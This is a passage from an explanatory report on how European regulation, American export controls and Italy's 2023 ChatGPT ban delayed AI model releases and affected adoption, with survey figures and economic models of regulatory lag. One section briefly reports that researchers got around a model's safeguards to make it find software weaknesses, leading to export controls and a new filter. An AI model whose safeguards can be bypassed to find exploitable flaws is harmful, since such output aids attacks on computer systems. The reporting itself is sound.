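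The delays became rarer over the eight years, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies withheld no publicly released model from either market. The researchers suggest that the companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell widely. Regulators had also explained more clearly how data protection law applied to language models. If clearer guidance was part of the reason, some of the earlier delays came from uncertainty about the law rather than its requirements.

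### How the researchers assigned causes

The 11 and 7 per cent amount to about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK. Their total is close to the 68 cases whose causes the researchers examined, so a model that a company held back from both markets apparently counts twice. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 cases. In nine others, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

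Data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models.

Public sources are weak evidence of a company's motives, because companies have an interest in blaming rules that they want governments to change. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new version of its Llama model in the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*. Meta named no particular law in that statement, and an outsider cannot tell whether it would otherwise have launched on time. Public sources could also understate the effect of regulation, since a company that describes a product as not ready may still be working on legal compliance.

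The difference between the EU and the UK is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what companies say. The two have broadly similar data protection laws. The EU had more delays even though it is a much larger market, which should have brought models there sooner, as it does with medicines. The researchers attribute this to EU authorities enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to language models. If they are right, the way authorities apply a law can matter as much as its text.

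Other differences between the two markets could contribute, such as the number of languages or the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. The researchers found no strong evidence that laws other than data protection had held models back. But they studied only four companies, and these did not include Apple, which cited the Digital Markets Act in June 2024 when it held back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU.

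Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that the study shows the rules are stalling AI adoption. The data don't establish this, because they record when models became available, not how many people used them. In the same article, John Lidiard, one of the researchers, concludes more narrowly that policymakers should consider delays when they design and apply AI rules.

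As with mobile phones, a comparison between countries also leaves out anything that companies delayed everywhere or never built. All four companies are American, so the figures cannot show whether European rules have driven European developers away.

### Why the AI Act was barely tested

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the 96 months in the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The high-risk duties had not begun. Companies sometimes react to a law before it takes effect, as app developers may have done with the GDPR, so the absence of delays in early 2026 is mildly reassuring. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

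The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models and order changes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

There seem to be no reports so far of a company withholding a model from the EU because of these powers. However, four months is a short time, companies do not always announce such decisions, and GovAI's data stop in May. A better test will come when the Commission first fines a company or orders it to change a model. If the comparison with the UK is a guide, companies respond more to how strictly authorities enforce a law than to when it begins to apply.

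### Access lost through American security controls

In June 2026 a US government order cut off Europeans' access to two leading AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

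Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but it also trained a new filter against the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

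Access to Mythos came back unevenly. In *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), the South China Morning Post reports that the US government let some "trusted" American firms use it again first. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to an earlier preview version throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the government.

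For Fable, a study like GovAI's would record no European lag, because Europeans and Americans lost access to the model on the same day and regained it on the same day. Mythos is a clearer case of Europe falling behind, though most Europeans would not have had it anyway, because Anthropic had chosen to limit it to a few partners. OpenAI has restricted some of its specialised models similarly.

GovAI's researchers conclude that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation, though their conclusion rests mainly on one episode of less than three weeks. Europe cannot remove this barrier by changing its own rules. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, could only appeal to Washington, calling Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington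 Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the shutoff increased Europe's appetite for AI that does not depend on the United States. If governments and investors act on that, a foreign restriction could help European producers.

### Italy switches off ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI discovered a fault that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Eleven days later the Italian data protection authority announced that the company must stop processing Italians' data. The authority found no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the system. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

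The ban is a good natural experiment in several ways. It came without warning, it affected one EU country but not its neighbours, and the authority acted on privacy grounds, not because of how Italians were using ChatGPT at work. This largely avoids policy endogeneity. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so few businesses can have depended on it.

### Software developers during the ban

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses difference-in-differences to compare more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France, with data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

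The 50 per cent figure is the fall in the chance that a developer published a "release", a finished version of a program for others to download. On an average day about 24 in every 1,000 developers did so, and the ban reduced that by about 12. The true fall could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. The estimate applies only to developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Those who listed none showed no clear change in releases, and neither group showed a clear change in total activity or in two broader measures of output.

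Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians searched Google more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and that use of Tor, which hides users' locations, rose. The researchers suggested that developers had lost time finding ways around the ban. They could not see which developers used these tools, so their data do not link the tools to lost time.

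Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the first and reached a different conclusion. It added Spain and covered more than 36,000 users. Less experienced developers in Italy produced more and better work without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to record any output in the first two working days of the ban, and the effect then shrank. Experienced developers showed no overall change but did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs.

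Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this finding to ChatGPT's frequent wrong answers, which beginners were slow to notice and correct. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and people overlooked those errors 39 per cent of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about beginners is not a reliable guide to what a ban would do today.

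Developers also had alternatives, such as GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, which kept working in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's chatbot Bard as another option, but Google did not launch Bard in the EU until July 2023. The study therefore measures the effect of blocking one tool among several, when developers could still get around the block. A ban on all such tools could have had a much larger effect.

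### Share prices during the ban

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how the ban affected share prices. They classed companies as exposed if ChatGPT could do or speed up many of the tasks in their industry, as in information and professional services, and compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks of the ban, the shares of exposed Italian firms did about 9 per cent worse than those of less exposed ones. The effect was larger for small and new companies.

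The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9 per cent figure does not measure the ban's cost to Italy. Investors may have expected other companies to gain from the exposed firms' losses. Large established firms, for example, might have benefited if the ban held back smaller rivals.

The 9 per cent fall is also far too large to reflect four weeks without ChatGPT. A company's shares are worth the present value of all its future profits. At a 5 per cent interest rate and with constant profits, losing the entire profit for April would lower an exposed firm's share price by only 0.4 per cent. A 9 per cent fall is equivalent to losing nearly two years of profits.

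If the ban caused the fall, investors must have expected further restrictions in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest something similar, because the shares did not recover in the two months after the service returned. But the shares could also have stayed low because something else was depressing them. Bertomeu and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that exposed firms react more to bad news about Italy. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022, these firms' shares did not fall in the same way.

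Their comparison of financial analysts is more informative about everyday work. During the ban, analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than analysts abroad who covered the same companies. Anything that happened to the companies should have affected both groups, so the difference suggests that some Italian analysts relied on ChatGPT. The analysts may also have been less able than programmers to get around the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that listed companies often restrict what employees can install, while many programmers work for themselves.

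### What a four-week ban can show

A short ban shows how people cope when they suddenly lose a tool, including how quickly they find substitutes and which of them struggle most, but it is weak evidence of how a lasting restriction would affect adoption. Neither team measured how many Italians used ChatGPT before or after the ban. Even if they had, the effect would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between countries, because a four-week pause in an adoption curve with a growth rate of 1 a year would leave a gap of at most 2 percentage points.

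People also behave differently when they expect a ban to end. OpenAI was soon negotiating with the authority, and most observers expected the service to return. A company could postpone a project for a month instead of retraining its staff, buying different software or moving work abroad. If the ban had looked permanent, some companies would have done those things, and others would have bought a compliant tool. The studies also leave out the value of the age checks and the new right to object, which remained after the ban ended.

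The ban's largest effect may have been on companies deciding whether to release their next model in Europe. It showed them that a single national authority could take a popular product off the market overnight, and GovAI's researchers list aggressive enforcement among the reasons the EU had more delays than the UK. Neither Italian study could have detected this effect, because each compared Italy mainly with other EU countries, and withholding a model from the whole EU would have affected them all equally.

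## AI adoption rates and what firms say holds them back

Statistical offices and Microsoft now publish figures on how many firms and people use AI, and pollsters ask firms why they don't use it. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread, because surveys define use differently and firms may not know what holds them back.

### Firms, workers and people

Estimates of AI use in a single country can be more than 20 percentage points apart. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from Germany's statistics office, Destatis, reports that 37 per cent of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26 per cent in 2025. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from the digital industry's trade association, Bitkom, puts the figure at 57 per cent. A study cited by IAB (2026), a labour market research institute, found that 31 per cent of German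 workers used AI at work in 2025. *Nutzung generativer KI-Tools steigt deutlich* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2026.

Bitkom's figure is higher partly because its poll covers only firms with at least 20 employees (*Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI*, 2026), and larger firms use AI much more. In the official survey, 73 per cent of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 33 per cent of those with 10 to 49, according to *Befragung zu IT-Technologien* (Knauth, 2026). The business surveys of the US Census Bureau and the British statistics office also include firms with fewer than ten employees, which would pull their figures below the EU's even if similar firms were equally likely to use AI.

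A firm can count as a user when only a few of its employees use AI, so the share of firms using AI may be higher than the share of workers. But employees may use a chatbot without telling their employer, so IAB treats its count of workplaces that use generative AI as a lower limit on use at work.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) instead estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft starts from usage data that its own software collects, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives most of the figures for the second quarter of 2026, and Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (2026) gives the French figure.

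| Measure | Recent figures |
|---|---|
| Firms with ten or more employees that use AI, 2025 | Denmark 42%, Germany 26%, EU 20%, France 18%, Romania 5% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | United States 43% (early 2026), Germany 31% (2025) |
| People aged 15–64 who use generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | Singapore 64%, France 50%, United States 33%, world 19% |

France ranks fourth in the world on Microsoft's measure of AI use in the population, and the United States ranks 21st, but AI adoption among French firms is below the EU average. Comparing people in one country with firms in the other could therefore support opposite conclusions about European regulation, depending on which country supplied the figure for people.

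The American figures are also hard to reconcile. About 70 per cent of working-age Americans have a job, so if 43 per cent of workers use generative AI at work, they make up about 30 per cent of working-age people. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts total use in the first quarter at 31.3 per cent, which would mean almost nobody uses AI only outside work. Either Microsoft's estimate is too low or the worker survey's is too high, and an error of that size could change a country's rank considerably.

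### One law and 27 countries

The best data for comparing countries come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, because every member state has to ask firms the same questions. Statistik Austria (2026) published the results for 2021 to 2025. Germany's 2026 figure is given above, and Finland's comes from *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (Statistics Finland, 2026).

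| Share of firms using AI | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 24% | 15% | 28% | 42% | – |
| Finland | 16% | 15% | 24% | 38% | 55% |
| Germany | 11% | 12% | 20% | 26% | 37% |
| Estonia | 3% | 5% | 14% | 23% | – |
| Poland | 3% | 4% | 6% | 8% | – |
| Romania | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | – |
| EU | 8% | 8% | 13% | 20% | – |

The GDPR and the AI Act apply throughout the EU, yet Danish firms were about eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian firms in 2025. In 2021, 3 per cent of firms used AI in both Estonia and Poland, but by 2025 Estonia's share was almost three times Poland's. Germany is also falling further behind Finland. It reached its 2024 adoption rate about half a year after Finland did, and by 2026 the lag had grown to about a year.

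Some of the reported changes in AI adoption are doubtful. The fall in Denmark from 24 to 15 per cent between 2021 and 2023 probably reflects how firms understood the questions, since they are unlikely to have abandoned AI in large numbers. Part of the 2025 rise came from Eurostat widening its definition of AI from seven technologies to eight that year, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

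Even so, the differences between countries are far too large to come from errors of this kind, and a law that all the countries share cannot explain them by itself. But the comparison does not show that the law has no effect. If EU rules had cut AI use by a fifth everywhere, then without them 52 per cent of Danish firms and 6 per cent of Romanian ones would have used AI, and the ratio would have been the same.

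National authorities enforce much of the law, so it is also less uniform in practice than on paper, as Italy's ban on ChatGPT showed. Nobody seems to have tested whether firms use AI less in countries with stricter authorities.

AI use differs just as much by firm size. In 2025, 17 per cent of EU firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 55 per cent of those with 250 or more. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that smaller firms lagged in every country studied. Compliance costs are a heavier burden for small firms, but so is the cost of hiring specialists.

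### Europe, Britain and the United States

Comparing the EU with countries outside it could in principle reveal a loss of adoption that all its members share. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, including all EU members, mostly from the first half of 2024. On average, 12 per cent used generative AI for their job, and national shares ranged from under 3 per cent to about a quarter. In Britain, 24 per cent of workers used AI software at work by the second quarter of 2024. In the United States, 26 per cent used generative AI at work in late 2024.

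The average European country was well behind Britain and the United States, but the leading ones were about level with them. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it can hardly have caused the gap unless employers were already holding back in anticipation. The GDPR could have contributed, but Britain has kept a similar law and was still ahead of the European average.

Europe, Britain and the United States also differ in industry mix, firm size and investment. A 2026 study by Bick and colleagues, which Henseke cites, finds that demographics, the kinds of firms people work for and encouragement from employers account for most of the gap between the United States and Europe. Better-managed firms encourage their staff more, for example by providing AI tools and training. Andrews and colleagues similarly found earlier that good management helped cloud computing to spread.

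That result leaves less of the difference for regulation to explain, but regulation could still play a part. A bank in Frankfurt might discourage its staff from using chatbots because its lawyers worry about the GDPR, while an otherwise identical bank in New York does not. A study that adjusts for encouragement would attribute the difference in use to the employer, even though the law caused the employer's caution. To separate the effect of regulation from that of employers' own preferences, researchers would need to know why employers encourage or discourage AI.

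### Registration in China

Since 2023 China has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. Generative AI is still widely used there, so registration before launch does not in itself prevent a technology from spreading.

It is unknown how much wider use would be without the rule. Unlike in Europe, American companies such as OpenAI do not offer their chatbots in China. This leaves a large market to Chinese developers and gives them a strong reason to register, which could offset the rule's burden on them. The duty to register also falls on the company that provides the service, so a shop or factory that uses a registered chatbot does not have to apply itself. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, will also place duties on some firms that use AI, such as those that use it to screen job applicants. The Chinese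 case is therefore better evidence about rules for developers than about rules for users.

### What predicts AI use

In Henseke's study, AI use depends heavily on occupational exposure, meaning how far AI could help with a job's tasks. A translator's job is much more exposed than a roofer's. Exposure raises use more among workers with a degree, those whose work involves abstract tasks such as analysis and writing, and those who have a say in decisions at their workplace. Workplace size makes no clear difference to this relationship.

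Exposure also has a larger effect in countries where more people regularly use computers at work and where employers provide more training. None of these factors is a measure of regulation, and with 35 countries, their effects would be hard to separate from those of other national differences. Training might also be more common in countries whose firms already planned to use new technology.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, extend the idea to 141 countries. They calculate a country's exposure as the average over its workforce:

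n = Σ (c × e) / Σ c

Here c is the number of people in an occupation and e is that occupation's exposure score. If half of a country's workers have office jobs with a score of 0.5 and the other half have farming jobs with a score of 0.1, national exposure is 0.3. The actual estimates range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg.

The share of white-collar jobs explains 91 per cent of the variation in national exposure to AI, income explains 77 per cent, and the two together explain 93 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence about adoption than they seem, because they measure exposure rather than use. The link with white-collar work also results largely from the method, which gives office jobs high scores and then averages the scores.

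In a country whose exposure is 0.10 higher, the rate of generative AI use is about 19 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure, and use of Anthropic's Claude per person of working age is about 12 times as high. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that use is above 50 per cent in some countries and probably below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences in exposure help explain this gap. Office-based and knowledge-intensive work makes up 61 per cent of employment in the United States, 14 per cent in India and 5 per cent in Mozambique.

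Exposure could also serve as a baseline for judging regulation. If strict rules greatly reduced AI use, EU countries should use AI less than their mix of occupations predicts. A shortfall could have other causes, such as language or weak management, but finding none would be evidence against a large effect. The method can't yet be applied to China because Murugan and colleagues didn't have detailed enough employment data for it.

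### The missing test of the AI Act

None of these studies isolates the effect of the AI Act. Henseke's interviews took place mostly before it entered into force. Eurostat's 2025 survey covers the first half of that year, when the Act had banned a few uses and required firms to make sure their staff understood AI. The staff requirement is not much of a burden. According to the European Commission's guidance, which AI Council at BCCI quotes, a firm whose employees write advertisements with ChatGPT should tell them about risks such as invented facts. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not begin until December 2027.

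AI use in Germany and Finland grew by more percentage points between 2025 and 2026 than in the year before. This is not evidence that the Act helped or did no harm, because both countries were approaching the steep middle of the S-curve and the models had improved.

A convincing test would compare different uses of AI within the same firms. Recruitment software will fall under the high-risk rules, while most marketing software will not. Researchers could measure how the gap in adoption between the two changes in the EU after December 2027, then compare that with the change in a country outside the Act, such as Britain. They would still miss effects on firms that had reacted years earlier.

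The test would also cover only a small part of AI use. German firms that use AI do so most often in marketing or sales (35 per cent), administration (31 per cent) and accounting or financial management (28 per cent), according to Knauth. Few of these uses are likely to count as high-risk.

### What Eurostat asks firms that stay out

In surveys, the share of firms that cite legal obstacles to using AI depends on which firms answer. Eurostat first asks firms that do not use AI whether they have ever considered it. In 2025, 86 per cent had not. Only the other 14 per cent, or 11 per cent of all firms, gave reasons for not using it, and they could choose several.

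| Reason for not using AI, EU, 2025 | Share of non-users that had considered AI | Share of all non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70% | 10% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | 8% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 53% | 7% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 18% | 3% |

A lobbyist could therefore say that legal uncertainty deters more than half of firms, and an opponent could say that it deters fewer than one in twelve. The firms that cite legal uncertainty make up about 6 per cent of all firms, including those that use AI.

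These figures give a rough upper limit on how much the obstacles firms reported reduced adoption. If every firm that mentioned unclear legal consequences had adopted AI, use in the EU would have been about 26 per cent instead of 20. If every firm that had considered AI and stayed out had adopted it, use would have reached 31 per cent, still 11 percentage points below Denmark. Most of the gap between Denmark and the EU average comes from firms that have never considered AI.

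Among firms that have considered AI but don't use it, legal worries are also about as common in countries that use AI heavily as in those that don't. About half of these firms mention legal uncertainty in Austria, where 30 per cent of all firms use AI, and 50 per cent do in Bulgaria, where only 9 per cent use it. The share among all non-users is higher in Austria than in the EU as a whole, at 11 per cent compared with 8 per cent, because more Austrian firms have considered AI.

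Surveys appear to disagree about whether firms find AI useful, and the same survey design explains why. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, notes that only about 2 per cent of medium-sized firms call AI not useful, and infers that most understand it might help them. But the survey put that question only to firms that had considered AI. IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of German workplaces without AI saw no suitable use for it. The share was 85 per cent even among those whose tasks AI could speed up the most. Many of these firms may be wrong about what AI could do for them, but changing the law would not by itself correct their view.

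About a third of the German workplaces without AI cited legal uncertainty and data protection as obstacles, most often in finance and health care. Eurostat's survey leaves out both sectors, so its figures probably understate how common legal obstacles are across the economy.

### Polls with a sponsor

Other polls give higher figures for legal obstacles. In a survey for the EU institutions, 49 per cent of small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps" named legal uncertainty as a barrier to wider use, about as many as named high costs (50 per cent) or lack of expertise (48 per cent). EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that the survey also covered software that helps managers assign tasks, draw up schedules or monitor staff, so some firms may have been thinking of employment law when they answered. Firms were also asked about barriers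 in general, and may have named some that had not stopped them from using AI.

DIHK's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026), from the German chambers of commerce, reports that about 60 per cent of firms see legal uncertainty as a challenge, though the question was about using data, not AI as such. Survey sponsors can influence results through the questions they ask and the answers they highlight. Business associations often campaign for lighter rules, and EU institutions can present the same uncertainty as a reason for new legislation. The EU survey, for instance, appeared while the Commission was preparing a job-quality law that it says will give firms more clarity.

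A result can be right even when the sponsor has an interest in it, and some results go against what one might expect the sponsor to emphasise. In a survey by Scheufen et al. (2025) for the German Economic Institute, which employers' associations support, the most common obstacle was the difficulty of judging what AI would be worth to the firm, at 63 per cent. Firms that described themselves as open to technology were more likely to report legal obstacles, probably because they had got far enough with AI to encounter them.

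### Why stated obstacles mislead

Firms may overstate the effect of law because blaming it is more comfortable than admitting to poor management or lack of interest. Naming an obstacle is also easy, and a firm that lists five may have decided against using AI because of only one. Even if the government removed the legal obstacle, a firm with nobody who understood AI would still be unable to use it.

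But surveys can also miss effects of law. Danish research cited by Henseke finds that employer restrictions are a leading barrier among workers who do not use AI. Some employers may have imposed these restrictions because of data protection law, but their workers would report only the restriction. A firm that says AI is too expensive may be including the cost of legal advice, and one that says it lacks expertise may lack a lawyer who knows the rules. Firms that have never considered AI might have done so if a supplier had launched a suitable product in their country. A survey of non-users also leaves out firms that use AI less than they would like because of the law.

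Most surveys also fail to separate uncertainty about a rule from the burden of complying with it. Suppose a recruitment agency could save €60,000 a year with software that ranks applicants, but must sign a three-year contract. Compliance will cost either €10,000 or €100,000 a year, and the agency thinks the two equally likely. If it signs now, it will gain €15,000 on average over the three years. If it waits for the regulator to explain the rule and signs only if the cost is low, it will gain €75,000 on average, though later. So the agency waits, even though signing now would be profitable on average.

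If the cost turns out to be low, uncertainty has only delayed adoption. But if the cost is high, the agency never buys the software, and the burden creates a lasting gap in adoption. Guidance can end the delay, as it may have done for model releases, but it can't close a gap caused by the burden itself.

Uncertainty does not always fade quickly. In 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect, 53 per cent of firms that had considered AI but not adopted it were worried about data protection, up from 49 per cent in 2024. The share citing unclear legal consequences rose by one point. These increases may reflect a change in the group, as more confident firms adopted AI and were no longer counted in it. Postponing the high-risk duties spares firms the burden for now, but those that want to see how the rules work before buying AI may wait longer.

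Eurostat's question about the law is whether it is unclear, so the answers measure uncertainty. There is no separate answer for firms that understand the rules but have decided that complying is not worth the cost.

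## Whether a regulatory delay in AI would last

No country has had a strict AI rule in force long enough to show whether it only delays the use of AI, so any forecast has to rest on theory and the record of other technologies. With most of those, such as hybrid corn and mobile phones, late adopters could catch up because adoption in the leading places eventually levelled off. But the best AI models keep improving, so a country that always gets them a year late stays a year behind even if everyone there uses them.

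### A fixed lag behind a moving frontier

Suppose that the value a user can get from the best AI grows by a fraction g each year, and that a rule makes every new model arrive L years late. Users in that country then fall short of the leading country by:

shortfall = 1 − 1/(1 + g)^L

The table shows this for two growth rates. The higher rate is double the lower one in logarithmic terms, so one year at the higher rate brings as much progress as two years at the lower rate.

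| Lag | Shortfall if value grows 50% a year | Shortfall if value grows 125% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 71 days | 8% | 15% |
| 9.6 months | 28% | 48% |
| One year | 33% | 56% |
| Two years | 56% | 80% |

Europeans waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, while the FDA's median review time for a new medicine is 9.6 months.

The percentage loss stays the same for as long as the lag does, so a review that every new model must pass can leave a lasting gap in what people get from AI, even though it only delays each model. The absolute loss keeps growing. If the best AI is worth €100 a year to a user today and its value grows by 50 per cent a year, a user who is one year behind loses €33 this year and €253 in five years' time.

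A single postponement does less harm. When it ends, people can switch straight to the newest model without working through the ones they missed.

The 50 per cent growth rate is an assumption, and industry growth figures are only a rough check on it. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But revenue also rises when more people subscribe, so it overstates how fast the value to each user grows. Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* gives a modelled estimate that AI is now worth about €0.2 trillion a year to Europe and could be worth €1.2 trillion by 2030 if adoption is fast. That is growth of roughly 57 per cent a year, part of it again from wider use. With slow adoption, the 2030 figure is €0.7 trillion, about 14 months behind the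 fast path.

Many users would lose less than the formula implies. A firm that uses AI to summarise emails may do almost as well with last year's model, while a research laboratory may not.

A regulatory delay can also overlap with other delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "slow diffusion" view, in which liability, infrastructure and the need to reorganise will hold up adoption however capable AI becomes. Suppose a bank needs two years to put its records in order before any model is useful. A one-year regulatory review of the model adds no delay if the bank can do this work at the same time, but adds a full year if the work can't start without the model. The paper also describes the opposite view, that advanced systems will adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. In that case, the other delays would shrink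 and a regulatory delay would matter more.

### When the gap would close or widen

If no rule fixes the lag, the gap depends on two things. Better AI may help the leader make further progress, while the follower can save effort by copying. A simple equation illustrates the balance:

dx/dt = (s − c) × x

Here x is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's AI to the follower's, s is how strongly being ahead speeds up the leader, and c is how quickly the follower closes the gap by copying. The gap widens only if s is greater than c.

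In an example with invented numbers, a follower starts one year and 33 per cent behind. After three and a half years, the shortfall has dropped to 18 per cent if c exceeds s by 0.2, risen to 56 per cent if s exceeds c by 0.2, or stayed at 33 per cent if the two are equal.

Users can mostly copy the leader by buying a subscription, so they should catch up quickly once a rule is lifted, although they would still need time to train staff and change how they work. British drivers and Brazilian offices caught up in a similar way, by buying foreign products. A country could still fall further behind if its firms had lost profits that they would have reinvested, or if AI had sped up research elsewhere. For that to happen, early access would have to bring large and lasting advantages.

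Developers are more likely to fall further behind, because they use AI to build AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview employees and study internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

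Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Benchmark scores also don't translate directly into economic value. The 125 per cent column in the table shows what would happen if the pace doubled, assuming value had been growing by 50 per cent a year and rose in step with the scores.

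METR's finding suggests that s is above zero for developers, but it does not measure c. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, rivals could gain a lot by copying, and leaders can slow them by keeping such information secret. A developer in a strictly regulated country can also use foreign models for its own research, but not models that the leading companies haven't released.

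The advantage may be confined to a few fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers self-sustaining acceleration more likely in the near term in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. A company could then pull ahead in software while its models improved at an ordinary pace elsewhere. The paper also suggests that adjustment costs, such as those workers face in finding new jobs, may rise with the speed of change. Slower change could reduce these costs, but the lag arithmetic doesn't include them.

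### A model in which waiting is best

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, in which case some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back and will keep suffering damage.

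Society doesn't know whether the disaster will come, but each year without one is reassuring. If μ is the believed probability of an eventual disaster and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability of a disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume an average wait of 20 years, so λ is 0.05. If no disaster occurs, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40.

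A sector should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − g₁)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g₁ and g₀ are their growth rates. α is how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the size of the damage, η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and ρ is the discount rate. The terms in square brackets add up the lost output and the damage that a sector would suffer over all future years if it could not switch back.

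In their example, half of the sectors using the new technology would be trapped, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

Faster progress leads to slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because waiting sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, a one-year delay loses 1.4 per cent of the total value of the new technology's output in the slower case and 0.2 per cent in the faster one. Only the more dangerous sectors should wait longer when progress is faster, however. In the model, the least dangerous sectors should start after about nine years in the faster case and 18 in the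 slower one.

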